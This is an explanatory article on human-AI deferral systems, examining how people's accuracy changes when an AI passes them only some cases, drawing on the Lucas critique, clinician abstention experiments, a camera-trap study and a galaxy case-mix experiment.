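# How people's behaviour changes when an AI takes over part of a task, and why data on people working alone may not predict the result

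## What changes for the person when a machine takes some of the cases

In many tasks that people once did alone, an AI system now decides the cases it handles well and a person decides the rest. A hospital might let software clear the mammograms that look plainly normal and send the others to a radiologist, or a website might let a classifier remove obvious abuse and leave the doubtful posts to moderators. Researchers study such arrangements under several names, including learning to defer, algorithmic triage and function allocation. The most readily available evidence for predicting how accurate an arrangement will be is usually a record of how people performed when they did the whole job. But the arrangement can change the person's work, so that record may not predict how well they will do on the cases left to them.

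### The combined system as a sum

*Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* (Straitouri, Singla and colleagues, 2021) describes a shared task with three policies. The human policy is how likely the person is to take each action in each situation, and the machine policy is the same for the machine. The triage policy is the rule that assigns each case, or each moment, to the person or the machine. The person, the machine and the triage policy make up the combined system. Deferral means the machine passes a case to the person instead of deciding it.

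Where every case has one right answer, the accuracy of the whole is simple to write down. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the error as a sum over automated and deferred cases. Turned round into accuracy, it reads:

accuracy = Σ p(x) × ( (1 − d(x)) × M(x) + d(x) × H(x) )

Here x is a kind of case, and p(x) is its share of all cases. d(x) is 1 if the machine defers cases of that kind to the person and 0 if it decides them itself. M(x) and H(x) are the chances that the machine and the person get such a case right. Only the decider's answer counts in each case, so deferring the cases where H(x) is higher than M(x) raises overall accuracy.

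The weak point is H(x), which designers commonly estimate from human-alone data, meaning records of people doing the whole task before the machine was introduced. Using that estimate in the sum requires the fixed-human assumption, which is that the person's accuracy on a given case does not depend on the triage policy.

### A forecast for 1,000 cases

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 800 are easy and 200 are hard. A person working alone gets 90% of the easy cases and 70% of the hard ones right. The AI gets 95% of the easy cases and 65% of the hard ones right. Since the AI is better on easy cases and the person is better on hard ones, the designer has the AI decide the easy cases and defer the hard ones to the person.

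| Arrangement | Easy cases right (of 800) | Hard cases right (of 200) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 720 | 140 | 86% |
| AI alone | 760 | 130 | 89% |
| Combined system, as forecast | 760 | 140 | 90% |
| Combined system, if the person falls to 60% on hard cases | 760 | 120 | 88% |

The forecast is for a combined accuracy of 90%, higher than the person or the machine could achieve alone. If the person's accuracy on hard cases drops to 60% once the machine takes some of the cases, combined accuracy is 88%, and automating everything would have been more accurate.

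The combined system was forecast to get only ten more cases in a thousand right than the AI alone. All of that gain came from the hard cases, where the person was five points more accurate than the AI. If the person's accuracy on those cases falls to 65%, the combined system only ties with the AI alone. It would have to fall to 50% before the combined system did no better than the person used to do alone, because the AI adds 40 right answers on the easy cases. Between 50% and 65%, the combined system does better than the person did alone but worse than the AI would alone. A manager who compares results only with last year's would therefore call an overall accuracy of 88% a success, even though the AI alone would have done better.

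### Case mix, response and skill

In the pessimistic version of the example, the person's own score falls from 86% to 60%. Someone who gets 70% of hard cases right will score 70% if they see only hard cases, so 16 points of the fall come from a change in case mix, the selection of cases the person receives. The other ten points come from a change in response, meaning that the person acts differently on the same case because the machine is present.

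In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) make this split for prediction models that do worse in use than in training. They identify the cases common to both settings, then measure how much of the extra error comes from meeting different cases and how much comes from a changed relation between case and outcome on the shared cases. When the same method is applied to a person instead of a model, the hard cases are the shared ones, and the split gives the 16 points and the ten.

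People's decisions can get better or worse when a machine takes some of the cases. Straitouri and colleagues warn that switching control back and forth between person and machine adds to the person's mental load, and that people's decisions may worsen in ways that are hard to predict from historical data. But a person with 200 cases to judge instead of 1,000 may be less tired and judge each one better.

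Over months or years, a person who no longer handles certain cases may lose the skill to handle them, or may get better at the remaining cases through more practice. If the machine were removed, a change in the person's response to its presence should disappear, but a lost skill would not return until the person practised again. A one-day trial can detect a change in response but is almost certainly too short to detect a change in skill.

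Whether a drop in accuracy looks like a change in case mix or a change in behaviour also depends on how finely the records describe each case. Suppose the 200 hard cases consist of 100 on which the person gets 80% right and 100 on which the person gets 60% right, but the old records group them all as "hard". If the AI defers only the second hundred to the person, their accuracy on "hard" cases drops from 70% to 60% with no change in behaviour. Cai and colleagues list unrecorded factors like this among the reasons the relation between case and outcome can appear to change, and they suggest recording more features as one remedy.

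### What reweighting can and cannot correct

The standard statistical correction for a change in case mix is importance weighting, which weights each old record by how common its kind of case is in the new setting, divided by how common it was in the old one. The method is meant for covariate shift, which *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) defines as a situation where the inputs differ between two settings but the outcome for a given input follows the same distribution in both. For instance, two hospitals may treat different populations, although the same symptoms point to the same disease in both.

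In the example, easy cases fall from 80% of the person's work to none, so they get a weight of zero. Hard cases rise from 20% to 100%, so each gets a weight of five. The weighted average of the old records is 70%, which is the correct accuracy for a person who now sees only hard cases but whose behaviour hasn't changed. A forecaster who used the person's overall accuracy of 86% would have predicted 172 right answers on the 200 deferred cases and 93.2% accuracy for the whole system. Reweighting lowers the system forecast to 90%. The true result is 88% because the person gets only 60% of the deferred cases right, and no weights based on case difficulty can correct for that drop.

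Weights only change how much each old answer counts. They can't turn the answer a person gave while working alone into the answer the same person would give after an AI has passed the case over, or after two years without practice, because the old records contain no behaviour under the new arrangement. Cai and colleagues say it may be necessary to collect and label new data when the relation between case and outcome has changed.

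Even when only the case mix changes, weighting the old data to correct for it has limits. *Stratified Learning* (2021) notes that the method requires every kind of case in the new setting to occur in the old data, and that weighting can reduce bias while greatly increasing variance. In the example, if the 70% figure rests on 200 recorded hard cases, its standard error is about 3.2 percentage points and its 95% interval runs from roughly 64% to 76%, which includes the 65% break-even point. The old records would therefore leave it uncertain whether the combined system beats the AI alone, even if the person did not change.

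### Stored records and live data

Machine-learning researchers distinguish kinds of training data by who produced them and when. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out the main types, and a shopkeeper looking for the best layout can stand in for the learning system. If she arranges the shelves, watches this week's customers and adjusts the layout from what she has just seen, her learning is on-policy. If she also draws on her notes from earlier layouts, it is off-policy. If someone hands her the previous owner's ledger and she must settle on a layout before the shop opens, it is offline. (The older term "batch" learning is best avoided, since, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out, it sometimes means offline learning and sometimes a process that goes on gathering data.)

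Training a machine policy and a triage policy on data from people working alone is both offline and off-policy. It is offline because the data were collected beforehand, and off-policy because they record the decisions of a person working alone rather than those of the policies being trained. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the general weakness of such training. The learner has no data on what would have followed from actions that nobody took in a given situation, and cannot try them to find out. In a combined system, deferral is one of those actions, because nobody in the old records ever received a case from the machine. A million more such records would give a very precise estimate of the 70% but no information about hard cases under the new arrangement.

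On-policy training uses data from the current combined system in operation, which is why Straitouri and colleagues add an on-policy stage after their offline one. But in normal use, as Mou and colleagues observe, the person's correctness is visible only on the cases the system defers. Once the AI takes all 800 easy cases, nobody finds out whether the person could still do them. An experiment can test this, for example by sending the person some easy cases at random. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021), which derives the best triage rule from the errors of person and model on each case, ends by calling for interventional experiments on a real application.

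### How far current methods still hold the person fixed

Most methods for learning to defer still rest on the fixed-human assumption, as several recent papers acknowledge. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists changes in expert behaviour among the things its model does not cover. Mou and colleagues relax part of the assumption by letting the expert's accuracy change over a session. They cite a workshop in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. This 11-point difference is more than twice the five-point margin in the worked example. But in their model the change depends on a case's position in the sequence, regardless of who handled the earlier cases, so the expert still does not react to the triage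 policy.

In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) let the triage policy affect the person's accuracy. Each case deferred to the person adds one unit to their accumulated workload, while a case the AI handles adds nothing. Accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines as the workload grows; one illustrative curve starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%. Deferring a case now therefore affects how well the person will do on later ones, so the designer can't decide each case separately. However, the people are simulated, and at a given workload they are equally accurate on every image. Their fatigue curves come from general psychology, not from observations of people working with the system. The simulation shows how to plan for a known reaction but doesn't provide evidence about what that reaction would be.

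### Older versions of the argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already described all of these changes in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks where operators watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. The case mix changes because designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The operator's response changes because someone who has not been controlling the plant lacks a current picture of its state. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator facing a sudden alarm has no such time. Skill can also decline, and a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". She adds that the first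 generation of monitors relied on skills acquired in manual work, which their successors could not be expected to have.

Her paper is an argument supported by scattered studies, and it gives no general estimate of the size of these effects. Some of the studies she cites also found benefits from automation, which can free people's attention as well as dull it. In one cockpit simulator, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot when they faced the full complexity of the cockpit. In another, pilots planned less deeply under autopilot in abnormal weather and similar conditions, but planned more when the aircraft itself had an emergency.

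Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, criticise dividing work by comparing abilities. The acronym stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", a type of list that goes back to a 1951 report on air traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. Dekker and Woods say that such lists assume a machine can replace a person without changing anything else. In their view automation "transforms human practice" and forces people to adapt their skills and routines, so a quantitative division of who does what cannot work. This seems too strong, because the sum above is correct for any combined system once someone has measured H(x) under the triage policy in force, and engineers do have to decide which cases to automate. But their objection does apply to the usual shortcut of taking H(x) from data collected before the machine was introduced.

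The most exact statement of this problem comes from economics. Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) criticised the use of statistical models of the economy to compare government policies. These models contain parameters estimated from past behaviour, such as the share of disposable income that households spend. To predict the effect of a new policy, the economist changes the policy in the model but keeps the parameters fixed. Lucas argued that the parameters summarise decisions people made under the old policy, and that people decide differently when the policy changes. For example, if a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, households immediately spend a larger share of their reduced disposable income, so a forecast based on the old share is wrong. In Lucas's notation, the fixed parameter θ becomes θ(λ), where λ describes the policy. The same change here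 replaces H(x) with H(x, τ), where τ is the triage policy.

Lucas's argument implies that good predictions under an old policy don't guarantee good predictions under a new one. A model of the radiologist, for example, could predict her solo readings almost perfectly and still be wrong about her readings of deferred scans. The parallel is limited because Lucas was writing about people who adjust their plans to what they expect, and nobody chooses to be tired or out of practice. But he also said that if policy changes come as rules that people fully discuss and understand, there is some hope of estimating from past data how behaviour varies with the rule. For a combined system, that would require records from several triage policies, with the people working under each one knowing which cases the machine would send them.

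## Clinicians and volunteers told that the AI has abstained

Designers rarely have records from several triage policies, so they more often simulate deferral using one set of cases that people and an AI have answered separately. Wherever the AI would have abstained, they insert the answer a person gave while working alone, then count the correct answers in the combined set. The method is inexpensive, puts no patient at risk and lets designers compare many triage policies on the same data. But it depends on the fixed-human assumption. In two experiments, researchers tested that assumption by telling people that an AI had abstained and recording what they did next.

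### How researchers simulate deferral

In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023) simulated an AI deferring to physicians when it was uncertain about a diagnosis of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a lung condition that kills about 40% of patients and that doctors often miss. Nine physicians had each rated up to 414 chest X-rays from 1 (certainly not the syndrome) to 8 (certainly the syndrome). The researchers put the AI's output on the same scale and treated the 20.8% of images with scores near the middle as uncertain. On those images, the physicians were right 69.8% of the time and the AI 59.6%. Using the physicians' answers for those images and the AI's for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 86.9% (95% confidence interval 83.5% to 90.3%), compared with 84.7% for the AI alone and 80.8%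 for the physicians alone.

The entire gain over the AI alone comes from the physicians' ten-point advantage on a fifth of the images. If physicians did ten points worse on those images when they knew the AI had abstained, the gain would disappear. The forecast accounts for the change in case mix, because it uses physicians' answers to the images the AI would defer, but it doesn't account for physicians answering differently once they know the AI has abstained. Farzaneh and colleagues call the exercise hypothetical and note that physicians might have rated their own certainty differently had they known they could pass a case to the AI.

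*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) simulates a system in which the clinician decides every case and a second model hides the AI's advice when it looks unreliable. The researchers took clinicians' decisions from emergency department records and wrote rules for when a clinician would follow visible advice. The simulated clinician always accepts it for certain patients, such as the elderly, and accepts it 20% of the time for the rest, but only when the AI rates the patient as worse off than the clinician did. In one task, about discharging patients from a Nashville hospital, the clinicians scored 0.905 alone on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the simulation, they scored 0.814 with all the advice visible and up to 0.914 with the poor advice hidden.

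When the advice is hidden, the simulated clinician repeats the decision in the record. Brown and colleagues say they did not consider how users would interpret a missing alert. They defend simulation as a first screen before an expensive randomised trial, which is reasonable if a trial follows.

### A test with 259 clinicians

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested whether clinicians who know that an AI has abstained decide as they would with no AI. The 259 participants, from nine US states, were mostly physicians but included 66 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each judged nine written cases drawn from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none. For each patient, clinicians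 therefore decided separately whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for the pulmonary disease. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the right answers.

The clinicians judged the first three cases without AI. Before the other six, the researchers introduced a tool that scored each of the three conditions from 0 to 100, and they randomly split the clinicians into two groups. The 125 clinicians in one group saw every score. The 134 in the other saw most of the scores, but for some conditions they saw the message "the model defers to you" instead. They first had to confirm that this message meant the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should judge for themselves. Clinicians in both groups made the final decision on every condition, so an abstention meant only that they got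 no advice on that condition.

Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to choose which AI predictions to withhold, a method researchers call an oracle. A working system would have to estimate which of its predictions are wrong. Of the AI's 135 predictions (three for each patient), the researchers marked 28 for withholding. The AI was right on about 10% of these, because the researchers had picked out its errors and added a few correct predictions to imitate an imperfect mechanism. It was right on 91% of the other 107, which both groups always saw. Three of each clinician's six AI cases included at least one of the 28.

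The main results, with 95% confidence intervals, cover only those 28 predictions.

| Clinicians' decisions | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decision | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Treated without needing it | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |
| Needed treatment and missed it | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |

Clinicians' accuracy fell by 12 points when they saw the mostly wrong predictions, and withholding the predictions restored five of those points. The remaining seven-point drop from working alone is not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments is significant at the 5% level. The intervals are wide and overlap, but this doesn't rule out a real difference, because the statistical model compares decisions about the same patients and accounts for some patients being harder cases and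 some clinicians being better than others.

Compared with showing clinicians a wrong prediction, abstaining reduced unneeded treatments but not missed ones. Suppose clinicians make 200 of these decisions, half of them about patients who need the treatment. At the rates in the table, they miss 31 treatments and give 40 unneeded ones when working alone. When they see the AI's wrong predictions, they miss 41 and give 55 unneeded ones. When they are told that the AI has abstained, they miss 42 and give 41 unneeded ones.

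A simulation that used the clinicians' solo answers would have predicted 31 missed treatments for every 100 patients who needed one. The experiment found 42, about 35% more. All three columns cover the same 28 predictions, so a change in case mix can't explain the difference.

In an earlier version of the paper, abstention appeared to reduce accuracy only slightly. Accuracy was 66% with no AI, 56% with inaccurate predictions shown and 64% with them withheld. Yet with abstention, clinicians missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments, in relative terms, than with no AI. Accuracy can stay level while misses rise if unneeded diagnoses or treatments fall, because it counts both kinds of error equally. In the example of 200 decisions, a clinician who misses 31 treatments and gives 40 unneeded ones makes 129 right decisions. A clinician who misses 42 and gives 29 unneeded ones also makes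 129 right decisions, but leaves 11 more sick people untreated. Jabbour and colleagues argue that in respiratory failure a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one.

Clinicians were still most accurate overall when the AI sometimes abstained. On the 107 predictions that both AI groups saw, clinicians made the right treatment decision 76% of the time with no AI, 81% in the group that saw every score and 83% in the group for which the AI abstained on other predictions. Weighting these figures and those in the table by the number of predictions gives an overall accuracy of roughly 73% with no AI, 75% with every score shown and 77% with abstention. A forecast that used solo answers for the 28 withheld conditions would have come to about 79%, so the fixed-human assumption would have made it less than two points too high. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would not notice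 the extra missed treatments.

A more serious problem is that clinicians always did the cases without AI first. Missed treatments then rose by about the same amount in both groups, ten points in one and 11 in the other. Random assignment only supports the comparison between the groups, whose missed rates were almost identical, so anything that made clinicians treat less in the later cases, such as haste or tiredness, could have produced the rise. There is some evidence against this. On the 107 other predictions, missed treatments fell slightly in the later cases, from 15% to 13% in one group and 11% in the other, but there the clinicians had mostly correct advice to help them. A third group that did all nine cases without AI would have shown whether missed treatments rise in the later cases anyway.

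Using an oracle let Jabbour and colleagues study the clinicians' reaction separately from the quality of the abstention mechanism, but it also made the abstentions unlike those of a real system. The AI was right on about 10% of the predictions the researchers withheld, whereas in Farzaneh and colleagues' simulation it was right on about 60% of the images it would have deferred. A real mechanism would hide much more correct advice, so the benefit of abstaining over showing every prediction would probably be smaller than in this study. The setting was also artificial, since clinicians took an online survey of about 20 minutes and received a $50 gift card. The researchers had chosen the number of participants to detect changes in diagnostic accuracy, not in missed treatments. These limitations make the size of the effect seem less trustworthy than its direction.

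### The camera-trap experiment

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, had already run a similar test on a simpler task. Conservationists use cameras that take a picture when something moves nearby, but heat and wind also trigger them, and about seven in ten pictures contain no animal. The researchers used pictures from the Serengeti that volunteers had labelled in an earlier project, and took the volunteers' consensus as the right answer. On a balanced sample of these pictures, a single volunteer was right 96.1% of the time and the AI 97.2%. A rule that always picked whichever of the two was right would have reached 99.4%.

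The AI in this system decides whether a picture contains an animal, but defers when its score falls between two thresholds. The researchers set the thresholds so that it deferred about 1% of pictures. On about 150,000 test pictures, it deferred 1,297. It would have been right on 57.7% of those, compared with 97.8% of the rest.

The researchers then recruited 198 people online, paid them £7 each and gave each of them 80 deferred pictures to judge. For each picture, they told participants that the AI had deferred, what it predicted, both, or neither. Each participant saw 20 randomly assigned pictures in each of these four conditions. The researchers did not tell participants that all 80 were deferrals, and they chose the pictures so that the AI was right on half of them.

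| | Prediction not shown | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Not told that the AI deferred | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Told that the AI deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

Bondi and colleagues report the two figures on the left, and the two on the right follow from the averages they give. Telling people about the deferral raised accuracy by three points on average, and showing them the prediction lowered it by 2.4 points. Both effects are statistically significant. People were most accurate when they were told that the AI had deferred but were not shown its prediction.

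The AI's predictions did harm because the wrong ones lowered people's accuracy more than the correct ones raised it. Seeing the prediction without any mention of deferral raised accuracy by 5.1 points on pictures the AI got right, but lowered it by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, on pictures it got wrong, which is worse than chance. Psychologists call the pull of a displayed answer anchoring. Bondi and colleagues attribute the imbalance to what people already thought. With no information from the AI, people's answers matched its correct answers 69.6% of the time and its wrong answers only 44.9% of the time, so a prediction had more room to mislead them than to help. Predictions also had more influence on people who were unsure of their own answer.

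The size of this harm depends on how the researchers chose the pictures. The AI was right on 50% of the pictures in the experiment but on 57.7% of all the pictures it deferred. At 57.7%, the same gains and losses would nearly cancel, and showing the prediction without mentioning the deferral would lower accuracy by about 0.7 points instead of 1.8.

Because allocation was random within each person's session, order can't explain the differences here, though it might with the clinicians. But Bondi and colleagues had no true solo condition, so the 58.4% is not human-alone data. Even when people saw neither message, they had already heard about the AI, practised on ten pictures with its help and seen its predictions on other pictures in the same session. The experiment shows that what people know about a deferral changes their answers, but it doesn't measure how far those answers differ from the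 ones they would give in a job without AI.

A gain of 3.5 points on the 1% of pictures that the AI defers adds less than 0.04 points to the system's overall accuracy. The same gain on the 20.8% of X-rays that Farzaneh and colleagues' AI would defer would add about 0.7 points, a third of the improvement they forecast over the AI alone. An error in the fixed-human assumption therefore matters more when the AI defers more cases.

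### Why a deferral message might help or harm

Bondi and colleagues suggest that when people are told the AI has deferred, they guess that the picture is difficult and concentrate harder, but the study did not measure how long people took. The clinicians also seem to have noticed the difficulty. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated cases with these predictions at 1.17 without AI and 1.27 when the AI abstained. Yet they missed more treatments when it abstained, and the group that saw abstentions spent a median of 20 minutes on the survey, only a minute more than the other group. A second look may be enough to find a distant gazelle in a picture but may not help much when a patient's symptoms fit several diseases.

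Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that clinicians read the abstention as a sign of "no disease", despite the check at the start. If so, they should have treated less often whether or not the patient was ill, and unneeded treatments should have fallen below the solo rate, but they stayed at about 40%. The results for nurse practitioners and physician assistants do fit this explanation, as missed treatments rose from 31% to 41% and unneeded ones fell from 36% to 28%. Among physicians, however, missed treatments rose from 32% to 43% and unneeded ones from 40% to 43%, which looks more like worse judgement than a tendency to assume "no disease". These groups were too small for a formal comparison, and the intervals are so wide that a moderate shift in either group could have gone undetected.

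Their second explanation is that the tool's other scores for the same patient may have distracted clinicians. When the tool abstained on pneumonia, it usually still displayed its scores for heart failure and pulmonary disease. A high score for heart failure might have made the clinician think of that diagnosis and give less thought to pneumonia. The camera-trap task had only one question per picture, so hiding the prediction left no other advice to distract anyone. This would explain the different results better than a general tendency to interpret an abstention as a "no". Researchers could also test it by checking whether missed treatments cluster in patients for whom the tool rated another condition as likely.

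Anchoring explains the harm that wrong predictions did in both experiments. It can't directly explain why clinicians missed treatments for a condition whose score they never saw, unless they were anchoring on the other scores. In that case, the partial-information explanation applies again.

It's hard to choose between these accounts because Jabbour and colleagues always showed clinicians the message when they withheld a score. The effect of reading the message therefore can't be separated from the effect of having scores for some conditions and not others. Bondi and colleagues varied the message and the prediction independently, so their result is easier to interpret. A clinical version of their experiment could hide some scores without comment in one group and abstain on all three conditions at once in another.

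Knowing about a deferral may not always matter. An experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, reviewed in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), found that having an AI delegate tasks to people improved performance whether or not they knew about it. Familiarity with decision-support tools could also make a difference. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in practice, missed treatments were 13 points higher under abstention than with no AI, compared with two points higher among the 78 who had. If experience is the reason, the effect may fade as people get used to a system. But the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference between the groups.

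### Measuring the response instead of assuming it

Neither experiment went on to retrain the abstention rule on the answers it had collected. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, describe a method that does learn from people's decisions with and without help. Their system chooses when to show someone extra information, such as an AI's prediction, and at least two people judge each training case, one with the information and one without it. From these decisions the researchers estimate the value of the information:

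VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x)

Here r₀(x) is the average error on cases of kind x without the information, and r₁(x) is the average error with it. The best policy shows the information where r₀(x) − r₁(x) is positive and largest, up to a limit on how often it may be shown. In two user studies, the learned policy did better than, or about as well as, letting people choose when to see the AI's prediction.

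The method measures people's responses instead of guessing them, but it still relies on a narrower version of the fixed-human assumption. Giacchetta and colleagues assume that a person's decision depends only on the information disclosed in that episode, and not on advice about earlier cases. A notice that the AI has abstained is also information, so if the people who supplied r₀ never saw one, their error rate may not apply to people who do. How people receive advice may matter too. Participants in the user studies seemed to follow the AI's predictions less when the system supplied them automatically than when they had asked for them. An r₁ measured from people who requested advice could therefore be too optimistic for a system that decides when to show it.

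## Galaxy images and the mix of cases left to people

Reweighting old records corrects for a change in the mix of cases only if people's judgment of each case doesn't depend on the other cases they see. In an experiment with galaxy images, people's judgments did change with the mix of images they saw. Two recent methods for deciding when an AI should defer to a person allow the person's accuracy to change, but neither accounts for this effect.

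### The standard rule for deferring

*Predict Responsibly* (2018) proposed the approach called "learning to defer". Earlier classifiers could already pass on a case, and the new step was to take into account who would decide it next. In the standard version, which Mou and colleagues set out, training minimises the average error of the combined system:

error = E[ (1 − d(x)) × 1(h(x) ≠ y) + d(x) × 1(m ≠ y) ]

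As in the accuracy sum, d(x) is 1 for a deferred case and 0 otherwise. The right answer is y, the classifier's answer is h(x) and the person's answer is m. The expression 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all cases.

The best rule comes from comparing the two possible errors on a single case. An ideal classifier picks the most probable answer, so it is wrong with probability 1 − max P(y = k | x), where k runs over the possible answers. The person is wrong with probability 1 − P(m = y | x). The system should therefore:

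defer when P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y = k | x)

In words, it should defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the classifier.

The term P(m = y | x) is the H(x) of the accuracy sum. Under the fixed-human assumption, it depends only on the case itself, not on how many other cases the system defers or what they look like, so the designer can decide each case separately.

Designers often train a network with one output for each possible answer and an extra output for "defer". On each training case, the loss rewards the output for the right answer, and also the defer output if the person got that case right. If α is the person's chance of being right, P(m = y | x), the defer output ideally settles at α / (1 + α) and the output for answer k at P(y = k | x) / (1 + α). Suppose the classifier's best answer has a 70% chance of being right on some kind of case, and people got 80% of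 such cases right in the stored records. The outputs are then 0.39 for the best answer and 0.44 for deferring, so the system defers. If people get only 65% of these cases right once the system is in use, the AI should decide them, but the trained network will keep deferring them.

Retraining the network on data from the combined system is difficult. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that learning to defer requires an answer from every human decision-maker on every training case. Data from people working alone can supply those answers, but data from a running system can't, because people answer only the cases it defers. A research poster from Feedzai (2022), which makes fraud-detection software, concludes that systems of this kind can't be updated with new data.

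### Which cases the machine passes on

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, first checked which cases three deferral methods send to people. Selective Prediction defers the cases on which the classifier is least confident. Compare Confidence also trains a model of the person's errors, and defers based on the difference between the two confidence scores. Realizable Surrogate trains the classifier and a deferral score together. The researchers set each method's threshold to reach a chosen coverage, the share of cases the AI decides itself. At 90% coverage, people receive about 10% of all cases.

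On chest X-rays, the task was to spot pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), which appeared in 3.21% of the training images. At 90% coverage, Realizable Surrogate deferred 38.1% of the pneumothorax cases, Compare Confidence 46% and Selective Prediction 48.3%. All three sent pneumothorax cases to people at about four or five times the overall rate of 10%. We would expect this if a classifier's confidence is lower for classes that are rare in its training data.

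If pneumothorax is as common in use as it was in training, 1,000 scans contain about 32 cases, and the person receives 100 of those scans, including 12 to 16 of the cases. Pneumothorax therefore rises from about 3% of the person's work without the AI to between 12% and 16% with it. Most of the scans the person sees still don't show the condition.

Pesenti and colleagues had to change the training data to make one class dominate the cases deferred to people. They removed many examples of that class from the training set, so it was far more common in testing than in training. With galaxy images, the class's share of deferred cases rose from 51.3% to 89.7% under Realizable Surrogate and from 53.2% to 91.2% under Selective Prediction. The rise was smaller under Compare Confidence, from 45.9% to 67.4%. On a set of tweets that people had labelled for hate speech, the share rose from about half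 to about 90% under all three methods. A hospital could end up with a similar imbalance if it bought software trained on patients very different from its own.

### 226 people and 150 galaxies

Pesenti and colleagues then tested whether an uneven mix of cases changes people's answers. They chose galaxy images because sorting them into smooth and non-smooth needs no expertise. A smooth galaxy fades gradually from its centre, while a non-smooth one has visible structure such as spiral arms. They took images that Realizable Surrogate had deferred to people, removed poor or ambiguous ones, and kept 135 of each class.

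The researchers recruited 300 people online and analysed data from 226, after excluding those who had left the browser tab more than once. Each person classified 150 images. Smooth galaxies made up 90% of the images for one group, 50% for another and 10% for the third. In the 90% and 10% groups, people saw all 135 images of the common class and a random 15 of the rare one. In the 50% group, they saw a random 75 of each. Smooth galaxies were therefore equally hard to classify, on average, in all three groups.

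Everyone read the same instructions, which said that an AI had classified a set of galaxies and judged these 150 better left to a human. The instructions did not mention the mix, and nobody learned during the task whether their answers were right.

| Share of images that were smooth | Smooth galaxies right | Non-smooth galaxies right | All images right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | 86% | 65% |
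| 50% | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 10% | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

The two approximate figures follow from the averages that Pesenti and colleagues report. Compared with the balanced group, people did worse on the more common class and better on the rarer one. All of these differences are statistically significant except the rise from 72% to 79%.

Averaging accuracy on the two classes equally gives 74%, 75% and 72% for the three groups, so people were about as good at the task in each. But in both lopsided groups, people made mistakes more often on the class that made up nine tenths of the images and less often on the other, so accuracy over all the images fell by nine or ten points.

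A forecast can use the balanced group's results in place of the old records. Reweighting them to a pile with 90% smooth galaxies gives 0.9 × 72% + 0.1 × 78%, or about 73%, but people got 65% right. For the pile with 10% smooth galaxies, the forecast is about 77% and the result was 66%. If people handle a tenth of all cases, these errors of eight and 11 points make the forecast for the whole system about one point too high. That error is small, but deferral may not improve accuracy by much more than that. In Farzaneh and colleagues' simulation with physicians, for example, deferral added about two points to the accuracy of the AI alone.

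Changes in case mix and changes in how people respond are separate terms in the arithmetic, but in this experiment the new mix caused the new response. So even a designer who changes only the mix can't assume that reweighting is enough.

The study used no live AI, but all the participants believed that one had passed them the images. The results therefore show the effect of the mix under that belief, not how these people would have done in a job with no AI. The lopsided piles were also far more extreme than the X-ray pile, which deferral made more even. If people's errors move towards the common class, a shift from 3% to 15% pneumothorax might change their answers in the opposite direction to a shift from 50% to 10%, but nobody in this study faced a shift towards a more even mix.

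### Missing rare targets or expecting a balance

Research before the experiment gave good reason to expect the opposite result. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching images for a target miss it more often when it is rare. Later studies found this "prevalence effect" in airport baggage screeners and in radiologists reading mammograms. In some experiments, making targets rarer raised the share people missed from 10% to 30% or 40%, although the targets were no harder to see.

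Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They distinguished sensitivity, which is how well people can tell a target from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence people want before they report a target. When targets became rare, sensitivity did not change reliably, but people became much more reluctant to report a target, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. The true figure may be lower, because smaller studies tended to find larger shifts and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the comparisons that qualified.

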